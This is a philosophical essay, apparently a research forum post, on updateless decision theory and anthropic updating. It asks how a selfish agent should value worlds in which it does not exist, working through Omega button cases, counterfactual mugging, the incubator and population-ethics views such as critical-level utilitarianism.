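In the remaining cases, Omega would still have woken you, but without giving you the button. Let L be the value of humanity's survival in dollars, and let e be the probability that Omega's prediction is wrong. There are four worlds:

| World | Prior probability | If your policy is to press | If your policy is to refuse |
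|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived, prediction right | ½(1 − e) | Button, L − 1 | No button, L |
| Humanity survived, prediction wrong | ½e | No button, L | Button, L |
| Humanity wiped out, prediction right | ½(1 − e) | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity wiped out, prediction wrong | ½e | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

Fallenstein's "naive" updating evaluates each policy using only the worlds where you would get the button under that policy. If your policy is to press, humanity has survived in a fraction 1 − e of those worlds, so pressing is worth (1 − e)L − 1. If your policy is to refuse, humanity has survived in only a fraction e, so refusing is worth eL. With L = 1,000 and an error rate of 1%, pressing is worth 989 and refusing is worth 10, so you press the button as if this could save humanity.

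An updateless agent counts all four worlds. Humanity survives with probability ½ under either policy. An agent whose policy is to press has a probability of ½ of getting the button and losing $1. Pressing is therefore worth ½L − ½ = 499.5 and refusing is worth ½L = 500, so the updateless agent refuses.

One reader thought that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also press the button. Another answered by asking what you would want to commit to before any of this happened. Committing to take one box makes the predictor put a million dollars in that box. Committing to press the button changes only the circumstances in which Omega hands it to you, not whether humanity survives, and then costs you $1.

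This is a good reply, but the example doesn't count against every kind of updating. Naive updating recalculates the probability of survival for each option, so it treats your choice as evidence about something that happened long ago. Suppose instead that you updated only once, when you received the button, to a probability s that humanity had survived. If you then considered only what pressing the button would cause, you would compare sL − 1 with sL and refuse to press it.

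Fallenstein also considered a modified rule that excludes a world only if no available policy would get you the button there. In this example, each of the four worlds includes the button under one of the policies, so the modified rule excludes nothing and gives the right answer. Fallenstein found it too ad hoc, because the set of possible worlds would then depend on which options we list.

### Indifference in place of updating

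In the incubator, applying the operator I to an agent's values had the same effect on its choices as updating. A reader of *SUDT* proposed a similar change for a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the future of humanity is at stake instead of money. The reader wanted to distinguish good and bad futures that the agent takes part in from those in worlds where it isn't present. If the agent is indifferent between the good and bad futures it is missing from, it can refuse Omega without discarding any worlds.

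Fallenstein calls the general rule pseudo-Bayesian decision theory. The agent keeps all the worlds and their prior probabilities, but assigns the same constant c to every outcome in which the person making the decision doesn't exist. This is the operator I with a stricter test for existence. In the button example, you wake up in every world, but the version of you who has been handed the button exists only in some.

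The rule gives the wrong answer there too:

- Press: ½(1 − e)(L − 1) + ½e(−1) + ½c = ½((1 − e)L − 1) + ½c.
- Refuse: ½eL + ½(1 − e) × 0 + ½c = ½eL + ½c.

With the same numbers as before, pressing is worth 494.5 + ½c and refusing is worth 5 + ½c. The agent gets the button with probability ½ under either policy, so c cancels and the agent presses whatever its value. Dropping c and dividing by ½ gives 989 and 10, the same values as naive updating.

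A better choice of c wouldn't help in this case, because the agent goes wrong by caring about humanity only in the worlds where it holds the button. If it presses, those will mostly be worlds where humanity has survived, and if it refuses, they will mostly be worlds where humanity is gone. So it pays $1 to move itself into the better worlds, while humanity's chances stay the same.

### Being created for pressing

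Fallenstein then mentions a case in which c decides the answer. Omega creates the agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. Suppose pressing again costs $1 and Omega is wrong with probability e. Let v be what the agent's life is worth in dollars before this cost. The expected utilities are

- Press: (1 − e)(v − 1) + ec
- Refuse: ev + (1 − e)c.

With an error rate of 1%, pressing is better if v exceeds c by more than about $1.01. For example, if v is 100 and c is 0, pressing is worth 98.01 and refusing is worth 1. If c is 150 instead, pressing is worth 99.51 and refusing is worth 149.5.

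An agent that updates naively would refuse in both cases. It considers only the worlds where it exists, and in those worlds pressing gives a utility of v − 1 while refusing gives v. The pseudo-Bayesian rule no longer gives the same result, because the agent's choice now changes the probability that it exists.

Setting c to zero by convention doesn't help. Suppose we lower the utility of every outcome with the agent by 200 and leave c at 0. A life that was worth 100 is now worth −100, so the agent refuses to press. The two scales lead to opposite choices, and if the zero point is arbitrary, we have no reason to prefer either scale.

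### Prometheus and the parent

An earlier LessWrong post, *You're in Newcomb's Box*, describes a similar case with a reward. Omega offers you two boxes with $100 in each, and you may take both or only Box B. Omega then tells you that a god called Prometheus looked at your blueprint before deciding whether to create you. He created only people he expected to take Box B alone, and his predictions were very reliable though not perfect.

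The post suggests that some people would rather not stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. An updateless agent who feels this way may still take one box, though we might expect her to take both. Suppose she thinks never existing is exactly as good as her life would be without the money, and gives both a utility of zero. If Prometheus is wrong 1% of the time, the policy of taking one box is worth 0.99 × $100 = $99, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $200 = $2. She would take one box unless she thought never existing was at least about $99 better than her life without the money.

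A reader proposed a version with different stakes, in which Prometheus creates only people who will choose to maim themselves over receiving a million dollars. The reader would take the million because he already knows that he exists, and the person he cares about is himself. An updateless agent may also take the million, but for a different reason. If c isn't too low, a maimed life could be worse than never having existed, and then the agent has no reason to maim itself.

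The post then treats natural selection as a kind of Prometheus. You exist because your ancestors had children, so perhaps you should have many children too, to make your own existence more likely. The author hoped readers would refute this, and one replied that evolution doesn't model your decision and that remaining childless can't make your birth less likely. If that is right, p is the same for every policy and c drops out. For the argument to work, your decision would have to be linked to your ancestors' decisions much more closely than by family resemblance.

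Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure. If the theory advised against having children, there is a good chance that the man wouldn't exist. He values existing very highly, even in misery, so the theory tells him to have children.

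This conclusion depends on c. Suppose his miserable life is worth 2, a childless life would be worth 10, and he would still have an even chance of existing if the theory advised against children. If we assume that he is certain to exist when the theory advises having them, the two options are worth

- Have children: 2
- Don't have children: ½ × 10 + ½c = 5 + ½c.

He should have children only if c is below −6. Schwarz's man may well have such a low c, because Schwarz describes him as valuing his existence so much. But a man with c = 0 could follow the same theory and remain childless.

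Schwarz treats the case as evidence against functional decision theory, because people who follow it have much worse lives in this case than people who consider only the effects of their acts. That comparison includes only people who exist. Including those who were never born would require a value for c. Schwarz would presumably answer that the man already exists and can't choose otherwise. He makes the same point about blackmail, where he thinks it is too late to consider how the victim might have avoided it.

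### Where would c come from?

Fallenstein objects to the pseudo-Bayesian rule by posing a dilemma about what c represents. If c represents something the agent really values, we should write it into the utility function and use ordinary updateless decision theory, without a special rule. Such an agent really should press the button in 2100, but it would have to be so selfish that it didn't care about a version of itself that was identical until Omega handed over the button five seconds ago. Fallenstein doubts that anyone has such preferences.

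Alternatively, multiplying by zero and adding c may just be a mathematical trick for imitating updating. Then we have no way to choose c, because Bayesian updating doesn't involve any utility for worlds where the agent doesn't exist. This doesn't matter as long as the agent's existence doesn't depend on its choice, because every value of c leads to the same decision. But in the creation case, c determines what the agent does, even though it was supposed to be meaningless. In the comments on *SUDT*, Fallenstein says it would be very odd for c to influence a decision if its only purpose was to reproduce intuitions about updating.

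This is a strong argument against using indifference to imitate updating, but a much weaker one against selfish preferences in general. A selfish Snow White can care about her own money in every world where she exists, including those where she receives different information, and give a single value to all the worlds where she doesn't exist. She still needs to find that value, but she doesn't use it to imitate updating.

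Fallenstein also asks whether you would care what happened in the real world if you were an l-zombie whose decision could still influence it. Fallenstein would, and many people probably would too when the lives of others are at stake. It is harder to say what an l-zombie could want for itself, so this test is less useful for setting a selfish person's c.

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a later LessWrong post, was more sympathetic to updating. The commenter thought that most future agents would have modified themselves to stop updating on their own existence, which seems strange if updating is correct. The commenter tentatively suggested that updating may be correct for those with indexical values, and that we may happen to be among the few who have them. Anyone who takes this view accepts the first half of Fallenstein's dilemma and still needs a value for c whenever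 her choice affects her existence.

### Caring less about worlds without oneself

In reply to Fallenstein, Dai proposed a compromise in which an agent would care less about worlds where the person making the decision doesn't exist, but still care about them somewhat. He wanted a compromise because full updatelessness seemed to him to conflict with selfishness. If we copy an updateless agent, both copies care about copy 1 equally, whereas two copies of a typical selfish human would each care more about themselves.

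His example is a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 after tails and gives $101 after heads to anyone who would have paid. A fully updateless agent pays, because this is worth ½ × $101 − ½ × $100 = $0.50. Now suppose that, after hearing that the coin landed tails, the agent gives the heads world a weight of w. Paying is then worth

½w × $101 − ½ × $100,

so the agent pays only if w is above 100/101, or about 0.99. With the usual prize of $10,000, any w above 0.01 is enough. An agent with w = ½ therefore refuses to pay for a chance at $101 but pays for a chance at $10,000. Many people would probably find this more sensible than always paying or always refusing.

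The same arithmetic applies to the version in *SUDT* where humanity's future is at stake. The coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing the way it did. The agent can secure a good future either in this world or in the one where the coin landed the other way, which is 999 times as likely. It will therefore choose the other world if it gives that world a weight above 1/999. A little concern for other worlds can be enough, although the reader who distinguished the two kinds of future thought that someone with such concern would still favour her own world, with some hesitation.

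One problem with partial concern is that the weight changes over time. Before the toss, the agent has no reason to favour either version of herself, so she would commit to paying in the $101 case. After tails, she no longer wants to pay. This is a milder form of the instability Dai found in the third design of *Where do selfish values come from?*. Like the agent in that design, she would give up something beforehand to prevent the change.

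The button causes more trouble. Suppose you give weight w to what happens to humanity in worlds where you don't hold the button. Pressing is then better whenever

(1 − w)(1 − 2e)L > 1.

With L = 1,000 and an error rate of 1%, you press unless w is above about 0.999. The more you value humanity's survival, the closer w has to be to 1 for you not to press. A weight that seems moderate in a bet over $100 can still make you give something up to be in a world where humanity survived.

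Dai also suggested avoiding this result by splitting the utility function into two parts. The part about other people would be updateless, and only the part about yourself would change with observations. Humanity's survival would then contribute ½L whether or not you press, so the only difference would be your own loss of $1, and you would refuse. This seems the better version of the proposal, although the selfish part would still be unstable in the $101 case.

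Neither version determines how the agent should value a world in which she never exists. Suppose a world has a utility of 100 whether or not she is in it, and she gives it a weight of ½ when she isn't. It is then worth 100 with her and 50 without her, so she prefers to exist. If we first subtract 200 from all the utilities, which should make no difference, the world is worth −100 with her and −50 without her, so she prefers not to exist. A weight of ½ therefore has no definite meaning until she chooses which outcome counts as zero, and she can't choose that without deciding how good it is for her to exist.

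## Can non-existence be compared in value with a life?

A selfish agent whose choices affect her own chance of existing has to assign some utility c to the worlds where she doesn't exist. If a life can be better or worse for a person than never existing, then facts about what is good for her might fix c. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, call the question of whether a life can be better or worse in this way "the existential question".

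### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome gives a short argument that non-existence can't be compared in value with a life. Suppose it is better for Snow White to exist than never to have existed. Then, if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her. But there would have been no Snow White for it to be worse for, so it can't be better for her to exist. If the argument works, it also shows that no life, however terrible, can be worse for a person than never existing.

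Arrhenius and Rabinowicz hold that a person's life can be better for her than non-existence, but deny that non-existence would therefore have been worse for her. They treat "better for" as a relation between a person and two states of affairs, which holds only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract and exist even if they never come about, but a person is concrete and exists only if she lives. The relation can therefore hold in a world where she lives, but in a world without her, nothing is better or worse for her.

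Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, holds that we can benefit people by creating them, but only in the sense that we create things that are good for them. In his view, they aren't better off than if they had never existed, because nothing has value for someone who doesn't exist. He relies on the principle, which he calls Accessibility, that if A is worse for someone than B, it would still be worse for her if A came about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this principle seems obvious only because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists.

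Their own view has the odd consequence that whether Snow White's life is better for her than non-existence depends on which of the two is actual. An updateless agent needs a ranking of worlds that doesn't depend on which world is actual, since she settles it before considering any observations. The agent could use the ranking that holds in the worlds with Snow White everywhere, but that goes beyond the view itself.

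Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, avoid this dependence. They argue that the usual metaphysical argument against comparing the two proves too much, since it implies that no world is better than any other for anyone. They suggest that "better for" relates two possible lives, understood as ways things might go for a given person, and that the person herself isn't one of the things related. Their account removes one reason for thinking the comparison is impossible, but leaves open whether never existing can be better or worse than a life.

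Others who answer yes disagree about why. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, and that failing to come into existence can, in an important sense, harm someone. Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, thinks that Holtug and Melinda Roberts both get the metaphysics wrong, but agrees with their conclusion for other reasons. According to Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Ingmar Persson argues that things can be better or worse for a person even in a world where she never exists.

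### Zero value, no value and incomparability

It is easy to run together three claims about non-existence:

- It has a value of zero for the person.
- It has no value for the person.
- It is incomparable with any life she could have.

Roberts defends the claim that a person who doesn't exist has a wellbeing of zero. In her example, Nora's life is so bad that it would have been better for her never to exist. Nora has no properties in a world without her, and Roberts says that this empty set of properties adds up to zero wellbeing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this contradictory, since having zero wellbeing would itself be a property. Bykvist also rejects the claim and says that non-existence has no value for anyone, not even neutral value.

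If non-existence has no value, it may seem impossible to compare it with a life. Thomas illustrates this with an analogy. The number two isn't redder than the sun, less red, or equally red, because numbers have no colour. Likewise, non-existence would have no place on the scale of how well someone's life goes.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that a person has no level of wellbeing in a world where she doesn't exist, but deny that this makes it impossible to compare non-existence with a life. They reject the principle that A is better for someone than B only if she has a higher level of wellbeing in A. On their view, non-existence can be worse for a person than a good life even though it has no value for her.

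The three claims constrain c differently. If non-existence has a value of zero, c equals the utility of a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If non-existence has no value but is comparable with lives, c may still have a definite place among their utilities. If it is incomparable with every life, no choice of c is correct. Leaving people who don't exist out of a sum doesn't avoid the issue, because the total is the same as if each of them counted as zero.

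### The guardian angel

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain how a life could be compared with non-existence without assigning non-existence a level of wellbeing. Suppose Snow White has a guardian angel who cares only about her. One outcome is better for her than another if the angel would prefer it for her sake. If she exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one in which she has more wellbeing. The angel also prefers a life with positive wellbeing to her never existing, and her never existing to a life with negative wellbeing.

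They offer two ways to understand the angel. It may just be a test, in which we find out what is better for someone by imagining ourselves in the angel's place. Or it may stand for an analysis, on which "A is better for her than B" means that one ought to prefer A to B for her sake. They admit that the analysis is circular if "for her sake" just means "caring only about what is better for her".

If the angel's preferences can be represented by expected utility, and if some lives are only slightly good and others only slightly bad, c has to lie between the two, at the utility of a neutral life. To find c this way, we need an independent account of which lives are neutral, because a life defined as exactly as good as never existing has utility c by definition. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, says that his zero level of wellbeing doesn't come from a comparison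 with non-existence. A standard of that kind could supply the value of c, though Dasgupta himself thinks that comparing a life with non-existence makes no sense.

### Value for a person and what she prefers

An agent's utility function represents how she ranks outcomes, which need not match how good they are for her. Broome denies that existing can be better for a person than not existing, but he still says that a person may prefer one history to another even if she doesn't exist in both. He was discussing Rabinowicz's early suggestion that one history is better for someone than another if and only if she prefers it, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz now call unsatisfactory. Nolan's example shows why. He would rather his parents had been happy and childless than tortured, but his preference doesn't make that outcome better for him.

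Broome's argument doesn't work for preferences. If Snow White prefers her life to never having existed, it doesn't follow that she would have preferred anything in a world without her. According to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, Bykvist accepts that Accessibility fails for preferences.

Snow White can therefore agree with Bykvist about value and still have a definite c. It would only need to describe how she ranks the worlds, and she could rank them for any reason, from a love of life to a horror of blank spaces in history. But she could no longer use her own good to determine what c should be. Someone designing a selfish agent would face the same choice, and could copy the guardian angel's ranking without claiming that it is the only possible one.

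### A chance of never existing

Most of the debate compares the certainty of a life with the certainty of non-existence, but an agent choosing a policy usually compares chances of each. Thomas asks what we should say about the value for someone of a prospect in which she might not exist, and he calls this the risky existential question.

In one of his cases, a woman in early pregnancy can take vitamin Z. Her child, Jill, would then have a 95% chance of existing and would have a very happy life if she did. Without the vitamin, Jill would have a 95.01% chance of existing, but her life would be mediocre. Thomas gives the happy life a utility of 10 and the mediocre one a utility of 1. With c for non-existence, the two options are worth

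- Vitamin: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05c = 9.5 + 0.05c
- No vitamin: 0.9501 × 1 + 0.0499c = 0.9501 + 0.0499c.

The vitamin is better for Jill as long as c is above −85,499. So almost everyone who accepts some value of c will agree that it is better for her, including people who think never existing would be dreadful.

If non-existence is strictly incomparable with any life, the two options may be incomparable too, because they give Jill different chances of existing. Thomas finds this hard to believe, since people routinely make choices like this in early pregnancy for the sake of the child.

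He considers a rule, conditionalism, that avoids both c and this incomparability. Under it, a prospect is exactly as good for someone as it would be if we assumed that she exists. The vitamin is then worth 10 and its absence 1.

Another of his cases distinguishes this rule from those with a fixed c. You have a frozen embryo that would become Jill, and you have three options. You can incubate it, which gives her a life worth 10. You can toss a coin and incubate it only if the coin lands heads. Or you can choose an option that is certain to create her but gives her a life worth 6.

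| Rule | Create her, life worth 10 | Toss the coin, life worth 10 | Create her, life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| c = 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Conditionalism | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Thomas shares the intuition behind the last row, that tossing the coin is just as good for Jill as creating her. To get this result from a fixed c, we would have to set c at 10, or at 20 if her life would be worth 20. Conditionalism in effect assigns to each world without Jill the average utility she has when she exists under the same policy.

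This means that no utility function over worlds can reproduce conditionalism in general. Suppose that in half of all worlds Jill exists whatever we do, with a utility of U. In the other half, a cautious policy is certain to give her a life worth 8, while a bold one gives her an even chance of a life worth 10. If we take her existence for granted, the policies are worth

- Cautious: ½ × 8 + ½U = 4 + ½U
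- Bold: (¼ × 10 + ½U)/¾ ≈ 3.33 + 0.67U.

The cautious policy is better when U is 0, by 4 to 3.33, but the bold one is better when U is 20, by 16.67 to 14. Yet our choice doesn't affect the worlds where she gets U, so in an expected utility calculation those worlds add the same amount to both policies and can't change which is better.

Thomas also discusses a weighted version, which multiplies the value of the prospect given existence by the chance of existing. The coin toss is then worth ½ × 10 = 5, less than the certain life worth 6. This gives the same numbers as setting c to zero, except when Jill is certain not to exist. But someone who uses this version because they think non-existence has no value can't explain why the certain life is better than the toss. Jill is better off with the toss if the coin lands heads, so the life worth 6 would have to be better than non-existence to make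 up for that if it lands tails, and they deny that it is.

If a life can't be compared in value with non-existence, two gambles may also be incomparable, even when they give a person the same chance of existing. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed. Under the first option, Jill gets a life worth 6 if it lands heads and never exists if it lands tails. Under the second, she never exists if it lands heads and gets a life worth 10 if it lands tails. The second option seems better for her. But someone who compares the options one outcome at a time can't call either better, because each comparison is between a life and non-existence.

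Snow White doesn't have this problem when she decides about the ticket in the incubator case, because in each world she exists under both policies or under neither. So even someone who thinks non-existence can't be compared with any life can rank the policies.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

We can also try to find c by asking what people would want if they didn't know who they were. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each imagined someone choosing between societies from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member she would be. In their versions, the chooser is certain to exist. Vickrey's and Harsanyi's choosers maximise average utility, which is the same as maximising total utility if the same people exist in every society. Rawls thought the chooser would instead favour the society whose worst-off member is best off.

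When population size varies, the outcome with the higher average utility can have the lower total. For example, one outcome might contain a single person with a utility of 100, and another a hundred people with a utility of 99 each. A chooser who is certain to exist picks the single person. As Thomas relates, the philosopher Gregory Kavka objected that this ignores the interests of people who might or might not exist. He instead gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone who exists in either outcome. Kavka let her decide on behalf of a client who might never exist, to avoid the question of how a chooser could doubt her own existence.

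Let M be the number of possible people in the pool, N the number who exist in some outcome, and c the utility of not existing. The client has a chance of 1/M of being each of them, so the expected utility of the outcome is

[Σu + (M − N)c]/M = c + Σ(u − c)/M,

where the sums run over the N people who exist. M and c are the same for all the outcomes, so the chooser ranks them by Σ(u − c). Each person who exists adds to the value of an outcome if her utility is above c and subtracts from it if her utility is below c. Philosophers call c the critical level and the resulting view critical-level utilitarianism. It is ordinary total utilitarianism if c is the utility of a neutral life.

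With c = 0 and a pool of a hundred, the client's expected utility is 1 under the option with a single person and 99 under the option with a hundred people. The single-person option has the higher expected utility only if c is above about 98.99.

If the client instead assumes that she exists, she has a 1/N chance of being each actual person. Her expected utility is then the average, Σu/N, which does not depend on c.

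The derivation needs the same pool for all the outcomes being compared. Suppose c is zero and we compare one person at 10 with three people at 6. With a pool of four for both, the outcomes are worth 2.5 and 4.5. If we used a pool of only two for the single person, that outcome would be worth 5 and would wrongly come out ahead. The size of a common pool, M, doesn't matter, because changing it rescales every outcome in the same way. Kavka can therefore use a different pool for each comparison without contradicting himself.

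The formula also assumes that c is the same for every absent person in every world, which is appropriate only for people who are selfish in the usual sense.

### Why the veil might matter

Someone might wonder why a moral judgment should match the choice of a self-interested person who has lost track of her identity. Thomas answers by deriving the match from three principles, and he replaces the chooser's preferences with what would be good for an individual. Suppose Ann has a life worth x and Bob has a life worth y. Thomas argues as follows:

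1. It doesn't matter who gets which life, so this is as good as tossing a coin to decide.
2. Under the coin toss, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of x and of y. A lottery in which both get x on heads and both get y on tails gives them the same chances, so it is just as good.
3. In that lottery, everyone is in the same position, so how good it is overall depends only on how good an even chance of x and y is for an individual.

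The argument still works if y stands for not existing. A world with only Ann is then as good as a 50% chance that both people exist and a 50% chance that neither does. To rank that world, we need to answer the risky existential question.

The steps can be challenged. Peter Diamond thought that tossing a coin for the better life could be fairer than giving it to Ann. Thomas replies that someone who prefers the coin toss for this reason should still prefer it if we make both lives slightly worse. She would then be choosing an option certain to have a worse outcome, apart from who gets which life. Egalitarians may also object to the second step, because Ann and Bob are certain to be equally well off only in the lottery where they share a result. Thomas similarly replies that an egalitarian would accept worse chances for everyone. A selfish agent doesn't have to accept any of these principles,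 since they concern what is best overall.

### The two calculations in the incubator

The incubator has a pool of two possible people, Beauty and Snow White. Let v be the utility of each person's life without a ticket. If both buy at price x, a client who might be either of them has an expected utility of [(v − x) + c]/2 in the heads world and v + 1 − x in the tails world. If they refuse, these are (v + c)/2 and v. Buying therefore adds

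½ × (−x/2) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

and the highest price is 2/3. Both v and c have cancelled.

If the client assumes in each world that she exists, her calculation is the same as the average utilitarian's, and the highest price is 1/2.

But she can also take her existence for granted just once, over the whole lottery. Before the toss, she has a ¾ chance of existing, ¼ from heads and ½ from tails. Given that she exists, the probability of tails is 2/3, as it was for the gnome that saw a person in its cell, and the highest price is again 2/3. The price of 1/2 requires her to assume that she would have existed however the coin landed. These two ways of taking her existence for granted differ in the same way as SSA and SIA.

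McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish three kinds of average utilitarianism that differ in this way. The first calculates the average utility in each world and then takes the expected value of that average. The second divides expected total utility by the expected number of people, the result conditionalism leads to behind the veil. The third calculates each person's expected utility given that she exists, then averages the results over everyone who might exist.

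We can apply all three to a version of the incubator in which heads always creates Beauty, so that only Snow White's existence depends on the coin:

| What the chooser maximises | Gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a fixed pool | ½ − ¾x | 2/3 |
| Expected value of the average | ½ − x | 1/2 |
| Expected total divided by expected population | ⅔ − x | 2/3 |
| Average of each person's expected utility, given that she exists | ¾ − x | 3/4 |

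In the last row, Beauty is certain to exist and values buying at ½ − x, while Snow White exists only after tails and values it at 1 − x. Their average is ¾ − x. If the machine chose between them at random after heads, each would value buying at ⅔ − x, and the price would fall from ¾ to ⅔. The price under this rule therefore depends on who gets created, even when the number of people and what they get stay the same.

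### What is wrong with the expected average?

Thomas argues against the rule that gives 1/2 by comparing two lotteries. In the first, heads creates ninety-nine people with a utility of 10 each, and tails creates only Ann, with a utility of −20. In the second, heads creates the ninety-nine with a utility of −20 each, and tails creates only Ann, with a utility of 10. The expected average utility is −5 in both, so the rule treats them as equally good. But the second is much worse for ninety-nine of the hundred people. Dividing the expected total utility by the expected population gives 9.7 for the first and −19.7 for the second.

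*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* has a case that doesn't require any view about the value of non-existence. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) compares two lotteries over the same two states, which we can take to be equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
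| First lottery | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, no Ann | 4 | 4.5 |
| Second lottery | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, no Ann | 3 | 5.5 |

Ann's situation is the same in both lotteries. Bob is certain to exist, and an even chance of 1 or 9 is better for him than an even chance of 1 or 7. So the second lottery is better for the only person affected, yet its expected average is lower. Bob's gain counts for less in the average when Ann also exists, just as the gain from a ticket in the tails world is halved when only one of the two people receives it.

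These cases count against the expected average as a measure of how good a lottery is for the people in it. They don't rule out caring about the average for its own sake, and for someone who does, 1/2 is still the right price in the incubator.

### Harsanyi's theorem with a changing population

Harsanyi also reached utilitarianism without a veil of ignorance. His 1955 theorem assumes that both individual and overall value follow expected utility theory, and that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. These assumptions imply that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If swapping people's positions never changes overall value, all the weights are equal. The theorem also assumes that the same people exist in every outcome.

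The obvious way to extend Harsanyi's approach is to treat non-existence as one more condition a person can be in, with its own utility. Thomas notes that this leads to critical-level utilitarianism, and that Harsanyi rejected this extension and insisted on average utilitarianism.

McCarthy and colleagues prove a more general theorem. Given any ranking of the prospects an individual might face, including prospects with a chance of not existing, at most one overall ranking of lotteries satisfies versions of the three principles from the argument about Ann and Bob. To compare two lotteries, we take any finite pool of people that includes everyone who might exist in either, imagine an equal chance of being each of them, and ask which of the resulting prospects is better for an individual.

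Adding extra possible people to the pool mixes both prospects with the same additional chance of non-existence. Which prospect is better must not depend on how many people we add, so the individual ranking has to satisfy Omega Independence, the condition that mixing two prospects with the same chance of non-existence never changes which is better. McCarthy and colleagues show that the overall ranking exists if and only if this condition holds.

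The theorem leaves the value of non-existence open. If the individual ranking follows expected utility and assigns non-existence utility c, the overall ranking follows the expected value of Σ(u − c). Conditionalism also satisfies Omega Independence, because it disregards the chance of non-existence, and it leads to an overall ranking by expected total utility divided by expected population. Even strict incomparability satisfies the condition, but then two lotteries are comparable only if they have the same expected population.

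The theorem allows infinitely many possible people overall, but only finitely many in any one lottery. McCarthy and colleagues show why with a lottery that picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and creates the one possible person who has that number. Each possible person has probability zero of existing, just as in a lottery that never creates anyone. If we judged lotteries by each person's prospects, the two would be equally good, even though the first is certain to create someone. An updateless agent whose prior covers an endless variety of possible people can't simply assume that a finite pool is enough.

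### Whose critical level is it?

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend critical-level utilitarianism without giving non-existence any utility. As McCarthy and colleagues describe their view, an outcome's value is the sum of u − c over the people who exist, where u is a person's utility and c is a constant. This ranks outcomes the same way as adding up utilities over a fixed pool of possible people and giving non-existence a utility of c, but here c is part of the theory of overall value and needn't be the value of anything for anyone.

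Broome reaches a similar view using a separability principle, which lets us ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. Thomas reconstructs the argument using lotteries in which only one person, Robinson Crusoe, could exist. Someone who agrees with Broome can say that a world with a happy Crusoe is better than an empty world, without saying that it is better *for* Crusoe. Each world's utility, including the empty world's, then depends on how good that world is overall.

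The distinction matters most if the critical level, c, is above the utility of a neutral life. Suppose a blissful life is worth 100, a life barely worth living 1 and a neutral life 0. If c is 0, a large enough population of lives at 1 is better than any given population of lives at 100, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Behind the veil, a life barely worth living is then better for someone than any chance below 1% of a blissful life, with non-existence otherwise. If c is 2, a chance p of a blissful life is worth 2 + 98p, which is always more than 1, so the conclusion no longer follows.

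But with c at 2, a life worth 1 is worse than non-existence. Thomas thinks it "smacks of inconsistency" to say that a life is worth living yet worse for the person than never existing. He finds it merely strange to say that such a life makes the world worse overall. The guardian angel account rules out both claims. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that one outcome can be worse than another only if it would be worse for someone who exists in one of them, and that adding a life with positive wellbeing isn't worse for anyone. They acknowledge that their view, together with a few other plausible assumptions, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

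A critical level of this impersonal kind settles very little for a selfish agent. Snow White could use Broome's theory to work out how much her existence adds to the value of the world, but a selfish agent isn't trying to maximise that. If she asks what would be best for her instead, she gets a number only by rejecting Broome's view that the comparison is impossible. The guardian angel would set her c at the utility of a neutral life, while Bykvist would say that her own good doesn't determine c.

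## What happens when agents who decide alike have different utility functions?

Suppose Beauty and Snow White have each decided how much utility to assign to worlds where she doesn't exist. Each now has a complete utility function, but the two functions differ because each woman counts her own money. Their decisions are still linked, so if they want different policies, at least one of them won't get what she wants. This conflict doesn't show up in the original incubator because the machine treats the two alike, so they have the same highest price.

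### One program with two goals

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility*, describes an agent whose goal is to gain resources. In his sense, an agent optimises a utility function if it pushes its environment towards states with higher utility under that function. If two copies of the agent share an environment, each pushes it towards states in which that copy has more resources. The copies therefore optimise different utility functions, although they have the same source code.

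Robert Miles, commenting on Skalse's post, attributed this to the word "I" in the agent's instructions, which refers to a different agent in each copy. The same happens in the rule that Beauty and Snow White share. Another reader gave the example of two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over dollars because each wants them in their own wallet.

Chris van Merwijk thought the word "I" wasn't needed for copies to have different utility functions. Two identical worms in different places have different effects on the world, and he concluded that almost any two copies will have different utility functions. A reader replied that the worms could be optimising the same function by taking different actions. That seems right, since two glider maximizers at opposite ends of a grid also act differently but want the same gliders. We can test whether two copies share a goal by offering one of them a choice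 between a small gain for itself and a larger gain for the other.

### The copying case

Dai's copying example in *Where do selfish values come from?* involves this choice. The egoist has an even chance of becoming either of two copies. One copy, the chooser, can keep one unit of pleasure or give the other copy two units.

| | Chooser keeps 1 | Chooser gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for the chooser | 1 | 0 |
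| Utility for the other copy | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility for the egoist before the copying | ½ | 1 |

The chooser's preference differs from the egoist's even though she has learned only which copy she is and nothing new about the payoffs. If both copies woke up without knowing their roles and could still set a rule for the chooser, they would agree that the chooser should give.

A treatment before the copying that made the egoist care equally about both copies would be worth having as long as it reduced each copy's payoff by less than half a unit. A binding promise to give would have the same effect on the payoffs, but the chooser would then regret it.

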